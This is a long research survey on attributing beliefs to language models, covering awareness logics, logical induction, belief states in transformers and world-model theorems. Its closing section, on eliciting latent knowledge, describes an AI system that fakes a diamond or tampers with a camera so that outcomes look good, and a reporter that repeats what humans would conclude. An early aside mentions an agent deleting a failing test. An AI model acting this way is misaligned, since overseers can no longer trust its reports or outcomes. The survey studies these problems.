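Bryan Wilder, who studies how models make decisions, argues in a blog post that we can't describe what a model believes without relying on the norms. Any behaviour fits some sufficiently strange set of beliefs and desires, much as two explanations fitted the agent that deleted a failing test. Choosing between such explanations requires some idea of what a reasonable agent would believe and do in that situation.

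On this view, coherence has a different role than it does for Hofweber and colleagues. A model need not have a duty to be coherent, but describing it in terms of beliefs is useful only if its behaviour is coherent enough for those beliefs to predict what it does next. If a model's actions follow from its beliefs, then once researchers know what it believes, learning the true answer should not help them predict its action any better. Wilder reports that strong models nearly satisfied this condition in simple decision tasks.

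People's stated probabilities often break the axioms too, as the speaker points out in Jessica Hullman's *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical dialogue about objections to the word "belief". Requiring exact coherence would therefore rule out human beliefs as well. No finite reasoner could meet that requirement, because none could notice every logical connection among its beliefs.

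The standard also has to apply to a particular believer. Wilder asks whether that is the model, the model with a certain system prompt, or the model partway through a particular conversation. Suppose a model gives "light travels through the aether" a credence of 0.9 when it plays Darwin and 0.05 when it answers as an assistant. It is badly incoherent if we treat it as one believer, but each role may be perfectly coherent if we treat them as two. Researchers could avoid this ambiguity by measuring coherence within roles and across roles separately. A model that is incoherent only across roles may be acting. There is much less reason to say a model has credences at all if it is incoherent within a single role when questions are reworded without changing their meaning.

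## How can logic describe a reasoner that misses consequences or lacks concepts?

Coherent credences require certainty about every logical truth, including theorems that nobody has proved. Standard logics of belief, which don't use numbers, similarly describe a reasoner that has drawn every conclusion that follows from its beliefs and has every concept it needs. Language models, like people, fall short of this ideal. A model may recall that Dallas is in Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas but fail to combine the two facts, and it may have no representation of a company founded after its training. Logicians have developed several ways to describe such reasoners.

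### Possible worlds and logical omniscience

In 1962 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka proposed that to know or believe something is to rule out possibilities. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019), Zoe can hear a hen clucking in the yard but can't see the yard, and the dog never barks. Her information leaves two possible worlds, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. There is a hen in both, so she knows there is a hen. There is a dog in only one, so she doesn't know whether there is a dog. The general rule is:

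an agent believes p if p is true in every world the agent considers possible

Logical omniscience, which means believing every logical consequence of what one believes, follows in a few lines:

1. Suppose an agent believes p and also believes "if p then q". Both are true in every world it considers possible.
2. Possible worlds obey the laws of logic, so q is also true in all of those worlds. The agent therefore believes q.
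3. A logical truth such as "q or not q" is true in every possible world, so the agent believes that too.

Halpern and Pucella (2007) point out in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* that this causes practical problems. Much encryption relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, so a logically omniscient attacker could break it. Analysing a system's security therefore requires a logic in which attackers can fail to work out what follows from what they know.

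### Filtering beliefs by awareness

Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, proposed a logic in which an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Their logic keeps Hintikka's definition but treats what it defines as implicit belief. It then gives the agent an awareness set, a list of sentences, at each world:

implicit belief in p: p is true in every world the agent considers possible

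awareness of p: p is in the agent's awareness set

explicit belief in p: the agent implicitly believes p and is aware of p

An agent can be aware of p in the logical sense while believing that p is false. Evaluation awareness is a different notion, a belief about being tested.

Suppose a travel assistant knows that today is 17 May, Norway's national day, and that Oslo's banks close on that day. It doesn't know whether it is raining in Oslo. Three possible worlds are enough to describe this.

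| World | p: today is 17 May | q: Oslo's banks are closed | r: it is raining in Oslo | Does the assistant consider it possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | Yes |
| 2 | True | True | False | Yes |
| 3 | False | False | True | No |

In worlds 1 and 2, p, q and "if p then q" are all true, so the assistant implicitly believes all three. If its awareness set contains only p, r and "if p then q", it explicitly believes p and "if p then q", but not q. It may therefore still send the user to a bank, even though it explicitly believes both premises.

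One might object that nobody can consider "if p then q" without being able to consider q. Many theories therefore assume that an agent is aware of a complex sentence exactly when it is aware of every basic sentence in it. This assumption rules out the awareness set above and leaves the following options.

| Basic sentences the assistant is aware of | Explicit beliefs among p, q and "if p then q" |
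|---|---|
| p and r | p |
| q and r | q |
| p, q and r | All three |

There is no row where the assistant believes both premises but not the conclusion. Generated awareness can therefore describe a reasoner that lacks concepts, but not one that has the concepts and misses a consequence.

Arbitrary awareness sets can describe both. They can even include "p and q" but leave out "q and p". In *Awareness*, Schipper (2014) suggests that this sensitivity to order could help model people who stop reading a list of search results once they find a satisfactory one. It could also represent the reversal curse, in which a language model recalls a fact in only one direction.

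But a logic this flexible explains little. Halpern and Pucella restate a theorem that, for any finite list of sentences, some awareness structure has an agent that explicitly believes those sentences and no others. If researchers fill in the awareness set by hand, it records the agent's failures without predicting new ones. Lorini and Song (2022), in *A Computationally Grounded Logic of Awareness*, make awareness less arbitrary by computing it from the agent's belief base, which is its store of beliefs.

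The theorem's proof uses an agent that considers no world possible and therefore implicitly believes every sentence. If the agent must consider at least one world possible, its explicit beliefs have to be consistent, so awareness logic can't describe an agent that explicitly believes both p and not-p.

### Why awareness may not be enough

Elliott (2018), in *Unawareness and Implicit Belief*, finds four senses of "awareness" in Fagin and Halpern's work: being able to entertain a proposition p, consciously attending to it, having considered it in one's reasoning, and being able to derive it within a given time. Elliott uses the word only for the first, which the other three require.

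Kubono and Tojo (2025), in *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability*, show that a reasoner can implicitly know something and be aware of it without explicitly knowing it. In their example, two students answer the exam question "Is angle x 30 degrees?" Both have learned all the facts they need, but only the first has in mind the rule about a triangle's exterior angles. Without it, the second can't reach an intermediate result and so can't answer. In Fagin and Halpern's logic, the second student still explicitly knows that the angle is 30 degrees, because the answer follows from what the student has learned and the question makes the student aware of it.

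Kubono and Tojo's remedy is to count worlds as indistinguishable if they differ only in things the agent is unaware of.

| World | Intermediate result | Angle x is 30 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| w (actual) | True | True |
| v | False | True |
| u | False | False |

Both students' stored knowledge rules out v and u. But the second student is unaware of the intermediate result, so w and v look the same to this student. In v, where the intermediate result is false, nothing would determine the angle, so neither student could tell v from u. The second student therefore can't exclude u, where the angle is not 30 degrees, and doesn't explicitly know the answer. The first student can tell w from v, and so explicitly knows the answer.

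This corrects the definition for agents that lack a necessary premise, but not for agents that have every premise they need and still miss the conclusion. Kubono and Tojo set aside cases such as a chess player who knows the rules but overlooks a checkmate.

Elliott's logic can describe the chess player because it specifies explicit beliefs directly instead of deriving them from implicit ones. It distinguishes broad implicit beliefs, which are everything that follows from the explicit ones, from narrow implicit beliefs, which are the consequences the agent can entertain. Suppose Iggy believes that Sydney is on the coast but has no concept of a kangaroo. "Sydney is on the coast or there are kangaroos in Cape York" is then a broad implicit belief for Iggy, but not a narrow one. For the chess player, "this move is checkmate" is a narrow implicit belief that hasn't become explicit.

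Elliott represents a proposition as a set of possible worlds, so an agent that believes p also believes everything logically equivalent to p. That is a poor fit for a language model whose answer changes when someone rewords the question. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, avoid this by giving each sentence a topic as well. They adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about King William III of England, who reigned around 1700. William could consider whether England could avoid war with France, but not whether it could avoid nuclear war. Adding "and England either can or can't avoid nuclear war with France" to a sentence about avoiding war gives a logically equivalent sentence, yet one that he could not grasp. Their definition is:

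an agent is ignorant whether p if it does not grasp the topic of p, or if it considers possible both a world where p is true and a world where p is false

The definition matters for interpreting a probe that can output "neither true nor false". If a probe gives this output for a statement about a company's merger, the language model may be unsure whether the merger happened, or it may not know what the company is. More evidence about the merger would help in the first case, but in the second the model would first need to learn what the company is.

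### Worlds with different vocabularies

Economists usually represent propositions as sets of worlds rather than lists of sentences. In 1998 Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini proved that, under a few plausible assumptions, a single set of worlds can't represent unawareness. Let u be the proposition that Iggy is unaware of p, and suppose u is true.

1. Someone who is unaware of a proposition is also unaware of being unaware of it. So Iggy is unaware of u.
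2. Someone who is unaware of a proposition doesn't know that they don't know it. So Iggy doesn't know that he doesn't know u.
3. Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular proposition. So "Iggy doesn't know u" is true in every world.
4. Everyone knows whatever is true in every world. So Iggy does know that he doesn't know u, which contradicts step 2.

Fagin and Halpern's logic avoids the contradiction because its awareness sets contain sentences, so an agent can be aware of only one of two sentences that are true in exactly the same worlds. Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper avoided it without sentences, by using several sets of worlds with different vocabularies.

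In their example, a share in a firm is worth $100. A lawsuit would lower its value by $20, and a new use for the firm's product would raise it by $20. The owner is aware only of the possible lawsuit, and a potential buyer is aware only of the possible new use.

| Vocabulary | Worlds | Who thinks in these terms? |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit and innovation | 4 | The outside analyst |
| Lawsuit only | 2 | The owner, who thinks a share is worth $80 or $100 |
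| Innovation only | 2 | The buyer, who thinks a share is worth $100 or $120 |
| Neither | 1 | The buyer as the owner imagines them, and the owner as the buyer imagines them |

In each of the analyst's four worlds, the owner considers just two worlds possible, both described only in terms of the lawsuit. The innovation is neither true nor false in those two worlds because their vocabulary can't express it. An agent is aware of a proposition if it can be expressed in the vocabulary of the worlds the agent considers possible. *A Canonical Model for Interactive Unawareness* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2006) showed that such worlds arise naturally if each is a consistent set of sentences to which no other sentence in its vocabulary can be added without contradiction.

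Joseph Halpern and Leandro Rêgo proved in 2008 that, under standard assumptions, these structures can describe exactly the same patterns of knowledge and awareness as Fagin and Halpern's structures with generated awareness. So they too can describe agents that lack concepts but not agents that miss consequences. Their advantage is that they contain each agent's own view of the situation, while an awareness structure shows only the analyst's view. The buyer couldn't study an awareness structure without learning of the lawsuit.

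### Knowing that something is missing

Nobody can know that they are unaware of a particular proposition, but people often know that there is something they haven't thought of. Halpern and Rêgo (2006), in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, express this with a quantifier:

the agent explicitly knows that there is some sentence x of which it is unaware

An agent can also have part of a concept. In *Partial Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2018), a buyer has read that quantum computers can factor numbers quickly but has never heard of qubits, which they run on. The buyer knows that a quantum computer is a computer with some further property, but cannot say what that property is. This is enough to think about how much such a machine would be worth, but not to write a contract that distinguishes it from a machine with a different unfamiliar property. The buyer could get around this by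 naming a particular company's product that has the wrong property, so a name can partly substitute for a definition the agent lacks.

Learning of a new possibility can change what an agent believes about familiar ones. In *Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020), agents imagine worlds that contain "shadow propositions", placeholders for things they haven't thought of. When an agent becomes aware of a new proposition, it can replace a shadow with it and rule out the worlds that had too few shadows.

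Suppose Ann sees a colleague do something odd. She is 80% sure that she has thought of everything relevant. She thinks the chance that the colleague is acting rationally is 10% if she has, and 70% if she has overlooked something. Her overall credence that the colleague is acting rationally is therefore 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7, or 22%. She then discovers a consideration she had overlooked. Even before she knows whether it applies, her credence rises to 70%, because she now knows that she hadn't thought of everything.

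A rival theory, reverse Bayesianism, requires the relative likelihood of familiar possibilities to stay the same when an agent becomes aware of a new one. Ann would have to keep the odds of rational to irrational at 22 to 78. Halpern and Piermont's approach seems better suited to an agent that knows its picture is incomplete, such as a coding agent that finds a configuration file it hadn't known about.

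### Knowledge as what a procedure can compute

Awareness logic is most natural for missing concepts. When an agent has the concepts but can't do the computation, Halpern and Pucella suggest algorithmic knowledge. It gives the agent a procedure that answers "yes", "no" or "?" to any sentence:

the agent knows p if its procedure answers "yes" to p

Their example is an eavesdropper whose procedure is to split a message into its parts and decode any part for which they have the key. If the eavesdropper intercepts an encrypted message together with its key, the procedure finds the contents. Without the key it returns "?", even though the encrypted text may determine the contents mathematically. A procedure need not be sound to describe correctly how a limited agent works. It may return "yes" for both p and not-p.

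Sometimes the agent's uncertainty matters more than its procedure. Suppose Alice doesn't know whether 2^24036583 − 1 is prime. It seems natural to say that she considers one world where it is prime and another where it isn't, but one of these is mathematically impossible. The impossible-worlds approach lets her consider both. As she calculates more, she can discard worlds she finds to be impossible.

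Credences obey all the laws of probability in an awareness structure, but they can violate those laws in a model with impossible worlds. For example, an agent could divide its credence about whether Quito is in Ecuador as follows.

| World | Probability |
|---|---|
| Quito is in Ecuador | 0.25 |
| Quito is not in Ecuador | 0.25 |
| Impossible world where both are true | 0.50 |

The agent's credence is 0.75 in both "Quito is in Ecuador" and "Quito is not in Ecuador", even though the probabilities of the worlds add up to 1. Halpern and Pucella prove that impossible worlds by themselves require only that each credence lie between 0 and 1. Impossible worlds can therefore describe almost any incoherent language model, but they give no reason to prefer one set of credences to another.

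### A standard for unproved sentences

Some credences in an unproved sentence are more reasonable than others. For a digit of π that nobody has calculated, 10% is a sensible credence that it is a 7, even though its value is already determined. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed logical induction as a standard for such credences.

They treat credences as prices in a market that opens once a day. A ticket on a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true, and its price is the reasoner's credence that day. Meanwhile a slow but thorough theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences. The traders are computer programs, and the time each may take on day n is limited by a polynomial in n, such as n³. The criterion is:

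no such trader can make its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay below a fixed amount

An assignment of true or false to sentences counts as possible on a given day if it is logically consistent with the proofs found so far. The criterion is weaker than the ban on Dutch books described earlier, because the bettor has limited computing time and the reasoner may lose a finite amount.

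Suppose a program can quickly write a new theorem every day, though the proofs take far longer to find. If the reasoner kept pricing some of these theorems below 90 cents, a trader could buy one, wait for its proof, collect $1 and buy another. The trader would never risk more than 90 cents and would gain at least 10 cents each time, so its winnings would grow without limit. A reasoner that meets the criterion must therefore give these theorems credences that approach 1, long before it sees the proofs.

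The criterion also implies that the credence in each sentence converges over time and that the final credences obey the laws of probability. Sentences that can be neither proved nor disproved have final credences strictly between 0 and 1. If the digits of π show no pattern that a fast program could exploit, the credence that a distant digit is a 7 approaches 10%.

These guarantees apply only in the long run. On any given day, the reasoner may be badly incoherent, and changing its credences on finitely many days never makes it violate the criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues give an algorithm that meets the criterion, but it relies on brute-force search and is far too slow to use. Researchers also can't apply the criterion directly to a language model with fixed weights, because such a model gives one set of credences instead of an endless sequence. They could test something similar by giving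 the model many mathematical statements and checking whether a simple betting program can find systematic mistakes in its credences.

### What would a language model's awareness set contain?

Kubono and Tojo suggest that, for a system with a knowledge base, implicit knowledge would be everything that follows from the knowledge base, and awareness would be the information currently in the system's focus. For a language model, the facts stored in its weights could serve as the knowledge base, but what would count as its focus is less clear. The comparison below is an illustration, not an established method.

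| Definition | A proposition is in the awareness set if | What it wrongly includes | What it wrongly leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded | The weights encode all its concepts | Propositions the model can't bring to bear on this prompt | Propositions about things that only the prompt explains |
| Decodable | A probe finds all its concepts in the activations on this prompt | Propositions whose concepts the model computes but doesn't use | Propositions whose concepts the probe misses |
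| Retrievable | The model answers a question about it correctly on this prompt | Propositions the model gets right by guessing | Propositions the model understands but can't settle |

The encoded set is the same for every prompt, so it can't explain why a model recalls a fact in response to one question but not another. It also brings back a slightly weaker form of logical omniscience. A large model has the concepts for most ordinary sentences, so under this definition it would explicitly believe almost every consequence of its stored facts. Yet the set leaves out "Velmark is in Norway" even when the prompt says that Velmark is an invented Norwegian town, though a model can reason about Velmark after reading that.

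The decodable set is an improvement because it changes with the prompt, but it also depends on the researchers' choice of probe and layer. A more powerful probe would enlarge the set without any change in the model. Another problem is that researchers usually test a statement by putting the whole sentence in the prompt. "Oslo is in Norway" then activates the concepts of Oslo and Norway, so finding them doesn't show that the model would have considered the sentence without being given it.

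The retrievable set comes closest to what the model can use, but it doesn't separate awareness from knowledge. A model may understand the question of whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even without being able to answer it. The set also breaks the rule that a reasoner aware of some basic sentences is aware of every sentence built from them. A model may answer questions about two facts correctly but fail a question that combines them. Researchers could record such failures only with arbitrary awareness sets, which fit any pattern of answers and so can't predict how a model will answer.

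Even a correct awareness set might not be enough to identify a model's explicit beliefs. The question "Is Austin the capital of the state containing Dallas?" mentions Austin and Dallas but not Texas, and the answer follows from facts that most models have stored. Under Fagin and Halpern's definition, the answer would therefore be an explicit belief if both cities were in the model's focus. Under Kubono and Tojo's definition, it would also depend on whether Texas was in focus. Replacing the model's features for Texas, as in the experiment described earlier, can test whether it was.

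Algorithmic knowledge seems a better fit for retrieval and inference, because a language model is a procedure that researchers can run. To apply it, they have to specify the prompt and how much the model may write before answering:

the model knows p, given prompt x and n tokens of reasoning, if it then answers "yes" to p

A model may fail the Dallas question with n = 0 and pass it with n = 50. The definition by Berglund and colleagues is a stricter version of the same idea, requiring a "yes" to every wording of the question. Both need a safeguard against models that answer "yes" to everything.

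Awareness still helps explain why a model fails. Suppose a coding agent wrongly says that a file is not "orphaned", its project's term for a file that no other file imports. Researchers could add the definition to the prompt without mentioning this file. If the agent then answers correctly, it probably lacked the concept or hadn't brought it to mind. If it still fails, but succeeds when it writes out which files import which, it had the concept but missed a consequence.

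## Must a good predictor contain a model of the world?

The logics above describe a reasoner whose beliefs are already specified. Researchers can also start from a task and work out what any system must keep track of to do it well. If they can prove that every good predictor needs a certain kind of internal state, they know what to look for in a language model before examining it. The main results concern sequence predictors and agents that pursue goals, and the two lines of work use "world model" in different senses. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term covers learned simulators, video generators and predictors of how the world changes, and that even an agent's policy (its rule for choosing actions) can count as implicitly containing a world model.

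### Tracking a hidden state

A hidden Markov process has a state that nobody can observe. The state changes at random from step to step and affects which symbols the process prints. Suppose a machine is always in state 1 or state 2. At each step it prints A with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.2 in state 2, and otherwise prints B. It then switches state with probability 0.1.

An observer who knows these rules but sees only the symbols should keep a belief state, which is a probability for each hidden state. The observer updates it in two steps after each symbol:

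1. Multiply the probability of each state by the chance that this state would print the symbol, then divide both results by their sum. This is Bayes' rule.
2. Allow for a switch. If b is now the probability of state 1, it becomes 0.9b + 0.1(1 − b).

The observer starts at 0.5 and sees A, A and B.

| Symbol | State 1 | State 2 | Probability of state 1 | After a possible switch | Chance that the next symbol is A |
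|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.400 | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.100 | 0.400/0.500 = 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| A | 0.740 × 0.8 = 0.592 | 0.260 × 0.2 = 0.052 | 0.592/0.644 = 0.919 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| B | 0.835 × 0.2 = 0.167 | 0.165 × 0.8 = 0.132 | 0.167/0.299 = 0.559 | 0.547 | 0.528 |

Two belief states can give the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) describes a process that repeatedly prints 0, then 1, then either 0 or 1 at random. An observer who starts reading at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the next digit is random and the one after it is 0. After 10, the next digit is also equally likely to be 0 or 1, but the one after it is 0 only a quarter of the time. An observer who remembered only the odds for the next digit couldn't distinguish these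 cases, and so would predict the later digit badly.

### Belief states inside transformers

If a process has three hidden states, a belief state is three probabilities that add up to 1, so one can draw it as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state. Shai and colleagues used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. Its possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

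They trained a small transformer only to predict the next symbol. They then recorded its 64 activations a at the end of the last layer for every possible input, and used linear regression to fit the correct belief state b:

b ≈ Wa + c

The fitted points reproduced the fractal, which became clearer during training. A flexible enough fit might produce any shape, so Shai and colleagues ran two checks. They fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and found the same pattern in the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the middle of the triangle.

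They also tested a process that prints two random digits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next digit. The last layer didn't represent all of them, but the activations of all layers together did. Distances between these representations closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95), but they matched distances between next-digit predictions much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore computed more about the future than it needed to predict the next digit.

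Training put the belief state in a form that can be recovered with a linear map. This is more informative than the presence of the information in some form, which is unsurprising because the input determines the belief state. The map is a probe, so it doesn't show how the network uses the belief state.

### Separate beliefs about separate things

A single belief state for the whole world would be enormous. If five things can each be in one of three states, there are 3⁵ = 243 combinations, so a single belief state takes 242 numbers (the last probability follows from the rest). A separate belief state for each thing takes two numbers, or ten in all.

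Keeping a separate belief about each of the five things loses information unless they are independent given what the observer has seen. Suppose two switches are either both on or both off, with equal probability. An observer with separate beliefs would give each switch a 50% chance of being on. Combining those beliefs as if the switches were independent would give a 25% chance that only the first is on, even though that can't happen.

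In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five independent processes at once. Each token encoded one combination of the five outputs, with nothing to indicate that it had parts. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the model's activations, whereas a joint representation would have needed 135. The five belief states lay in nearly perpendicular subspaces.

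The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, which meant that separate beliefs lost some information. The models still used about ten dimensions early in training, and added more later only if there was enough noise. Transformers therefore seem to be biased towards separate beliefs, even when these are somewhat less accurate. This is encouraging for anyone who hopes to read a model's beliefs one at a time, but the data were synthetic and the models were small.

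### From invented symbols to English

Nobody knows the hidden states behind ordinary English, so there are no correct belief states to compare a model with. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) addresses this by adding a known hidden state. Jerpelea had a language model write ordinary-looking text and steered the model at each token along one of eight unrelated directions. From one token to the next, the direction had a 95% chance of staying the same and otherwise switched to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a new 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone.

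A linear map from this model's activations accounted for about half of the variation in the correct belief state (R² = 0.49). The map identified the active direction correctly 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer with full access to the steered writer.

Much of this success doesn't require knowing how the hidden state changes. A second model was trained on text in which the direction could jump to any of the other seven, and it still scored 0.41 on the original text. It had presumably learned to recognise each direction from its effect on the words. The difference of 0.08 between the two models disappeared on the part of each document before the first change, where knowing the ring can't help. This is good evidence that the first model had learned something about the ring, but the effect is small.

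Existing language models also seem to track some hidden quantities. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Llama 3.2 was given numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, its predictions were close to the true curve, and its activations varied systematically with the curve's mean and spread. When the curve changed partway through, the model quickly moved its predicted mean and temporarily widened its predicted spread, as a sensible observer would.

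Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for belief states without deciding in advance what they would be about. The search found 13 groups of features whose activations seemed to fill a triangle or a similar shape with four corners. Such a shape can arise without graded belief if each feature covers a different region. Levinson therefore tested whether a point's position in the shape predicted the next token better than the best single feature did. Position was the better predictor in five of the 13 groups and in none of three groups assembled at random.

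One of the five groups, apparently related to whether a text is in the first, second or third person, also scored highest when Levinson steered the model. But its score was 0.42, against 0.36 for the best random group. The group's advantage in prediction also appeared only near the corners, where the model would be almost certain, and not in the middle, where it would be uncertain. Levinson calls the findings preliminary, which seems right.

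Even a belief that probes can decode may not explain what a model does. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) examined models that had to infer a user's preferences and choose among flights. After fine-tuning, probes could decode beliefs about the preferences from the middle layers onwards, but the accuracy of the decoded beliefs did not predict how close the models' choices came to the ideal ones.

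### What a capable agent's choices reveal

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal copy of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result that points the other way. By a world model they mean an estimate of P, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. They make three assumptions:

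- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its probabilities never change, and every state can be reached from every other.
- The agent sees the full state, and its choices involve no randomness.
- The agent can pursue any goal with up to n subgoals, and its chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Anyone who can give the agent goals and observe its choices can then calculate an estimate P̂ such that

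|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof turns each probability into a series of bets. Suppose a spring-loaded door opens 35% of the time when a robot pushes it, and we want to recover that number from the robot's choices. We have the robot press a red or green button, then push the door 20 times. If it pressed red, it meets its goal when the door opens at most k times; if it pressed green, the door must open more than k times. The robot can't change the door's odds of opening, so it should press the button for the likelier outcome.

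| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 75% | Green |
| 6 | 42% | 58% | Green |
| 7 | 60% | 40% | Red |
| 8 | 76% | 24% | Red |

We raise k until the robot switches from green to red. A perfect agent switches at k = 7, which gives an estimate of (7 − ½)/20, or 0.325. A robot with δ = 0.3 might switch at 6, giving 0.275. Repeating this for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole model. With 20 pushes the goal has 41 subgoals, and the formula limits a perfect agent's error to at most 0.11. With 200 pushes the limit is 0.03.

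The result depends on the agent having goals that take several steps. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action doesn't need to contain a model of the world. If all actions have the same effects, every choice is equally good whatever the probabilities of those effects are, so no one can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices.

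They tried a simpler version of the procedure on agents in an artificial environment with 20 states and 5 actions. With the longest goals, the average error fell from 0.155 for agents trained on 500 steps to 0.031 for those trained on 10,000. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the procedure worked even where the theorem gives no guarantee. But these agents planned with an explicit model learned from experience, so the experiment tests the recovery procedure and doesn't show whether agents built without a model acquire one.

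*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises a related 2024 theorem by Richens and Everitt as showing that an agent that does well across a family of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model. Coping with such changes requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed environment. For example, if two lamps always light up together, an agent can plan well without knowing which lamp controls the other, but it needs to know this to predict what happens when someone unplugs one of them.

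### Memory, chance and partial views

Real agents rarely see everything, and many choose partly at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to both cases, provided that δ is below ½. Oddly, as Cifuentes acknowledges, the extension applies even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals refer to the real states and the agent can achieve a goal without noticing. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world.

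Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, proves a result closer to belief states. Suppose two histories end with the same observation, but an event has a 90% chance after the first and a 10% chance after the second. An agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories must bet the same way after both, so if they are equally common it wins half the time. An agent that remembers the difference can win 90% of the time. Good average performance on such bets therefore requires a memory that separates the two histories.

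These bets don't reveal how likely the agent considers the event, since probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9 lead to the same choice. The same problem arose with the coding agent that opened the date parser before the network code. Nayebi solves this by letting the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If the agent bets on the event when the lottery's chance is 5%, 15% and so on up to 65%, but enters the lottery when its chance is 75% or higher, the estimate of the agent's probability for the event is 0.7.

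Someone who only watches an agent act may learn much less. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) proves that identifying an individual transition probability requires tests beyond observing the agent's policy. It also notes that general agents are typically near-optimal only at certain decisive steps. Nayebi similarly points out that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must draw distinctions its tasks never test.

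### From hidden states to beliefs

Someone who knows what the hidden states are can calculate credences from a belief state, although the belief state itself isn't a list of propositions. For example, the hidden states might be that a program's fault lies in its date parser, its network code, both or neither.

| Hidden state | Probability |
|---|---|
| Only the parser is faulty | 0.5 |
| Only the network code is faulty | 0.2 |
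| Both are faulty | 0.1 |
| Neither is faulty | 0.2 |

The credence that the parser is faulty is 0.5 + 0.1, or 0.6. The hidden states work like possible worlds, each with a probability, so the credences are always coherent. The credences measured in real models are not always coherent, and rewording a question can change them a great deal, so a single belief state of this kind can't explain all of a model's answers.

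For ordinary text, nobody has such a table. The text doesn't determine a unique set of hidden states either, because splitting one state into two that behave identically changes nothing observable. The states that help to predict text also include facts about its author. On a flat-Earth forum, a model should assign a probability near 1 to the next writer believing that the Earth is flat, and it can do so without assigning any probability to the Earth being flat. Even a perfect predictor's belief state would therefore combine information about the world with information about what people say about it.

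The theorems about agents have a different limitation, which is that they show an agent's choices contain enough information to reconstruct its environment, but not that the agent has a component that represents it. A lookup table listing the right button for every bet about the door would pass the test without predicting anything. Richens and colleagues state that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses the model or what the agent knows about its environment. In the terms used earlier for facts about Oslo, the theorem shows that the information is encoded and that we can recover it by asking the agent suitable questions.

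Because the procedure assumes that the agent performs well, it also recovers the true probabilities, which may differ from the agent's beliefs. Richens and colleagues show that one can recover the agent's own model, including its errors, by assuming instead that the agent performs well by the standards of that model. This would come much closer to reading its beliefs, but it assumes that the agent has a model and acts on it, which is the point in dispute for language models.

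## What if a model's concepts do not match ours?

Researchers can infer a robot's model of a door from its choices because they can name the outcome they are asking about. A more capable system might predict the world using quantities that nobody has named, so it might know something important that researchers don't know how to ask about. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem.

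### The vault and the camera

In their story, an AI system guards a diamond that is filmed by a camera. The system's predictor takes the recording so far and a planned series of actions, and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system searches through many plans and carries out the one whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans will look good because they swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video from such a plan correctly, the predictor presumably has to represent the swap or the tampering, so in some sense it "knows" about it.

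Christiano and colleagues want to train a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People can train it only on cases where they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases. The direct translator finds what the predictor's state represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the predicted video.

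| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Can people label it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robber fails in full view | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A robber succeeds in full view | No | No | Yes |
| A robber loops the video, then succeeds | No | Yes | No |

The reporters give different answers only in the last row, which can't be in the training data, so both get the same score in training. If people mislabel some cases in a predictable way, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes. The unsupervised probes that followed Alice's opinion of a film similarly picked up somebody's view instead of the facts.

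Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into a theorem. They represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model A, which gives a probability to each value of each variable, and define

honest answer about Y = the value y with the highest Pr_A(Y = y given what the agent observes)

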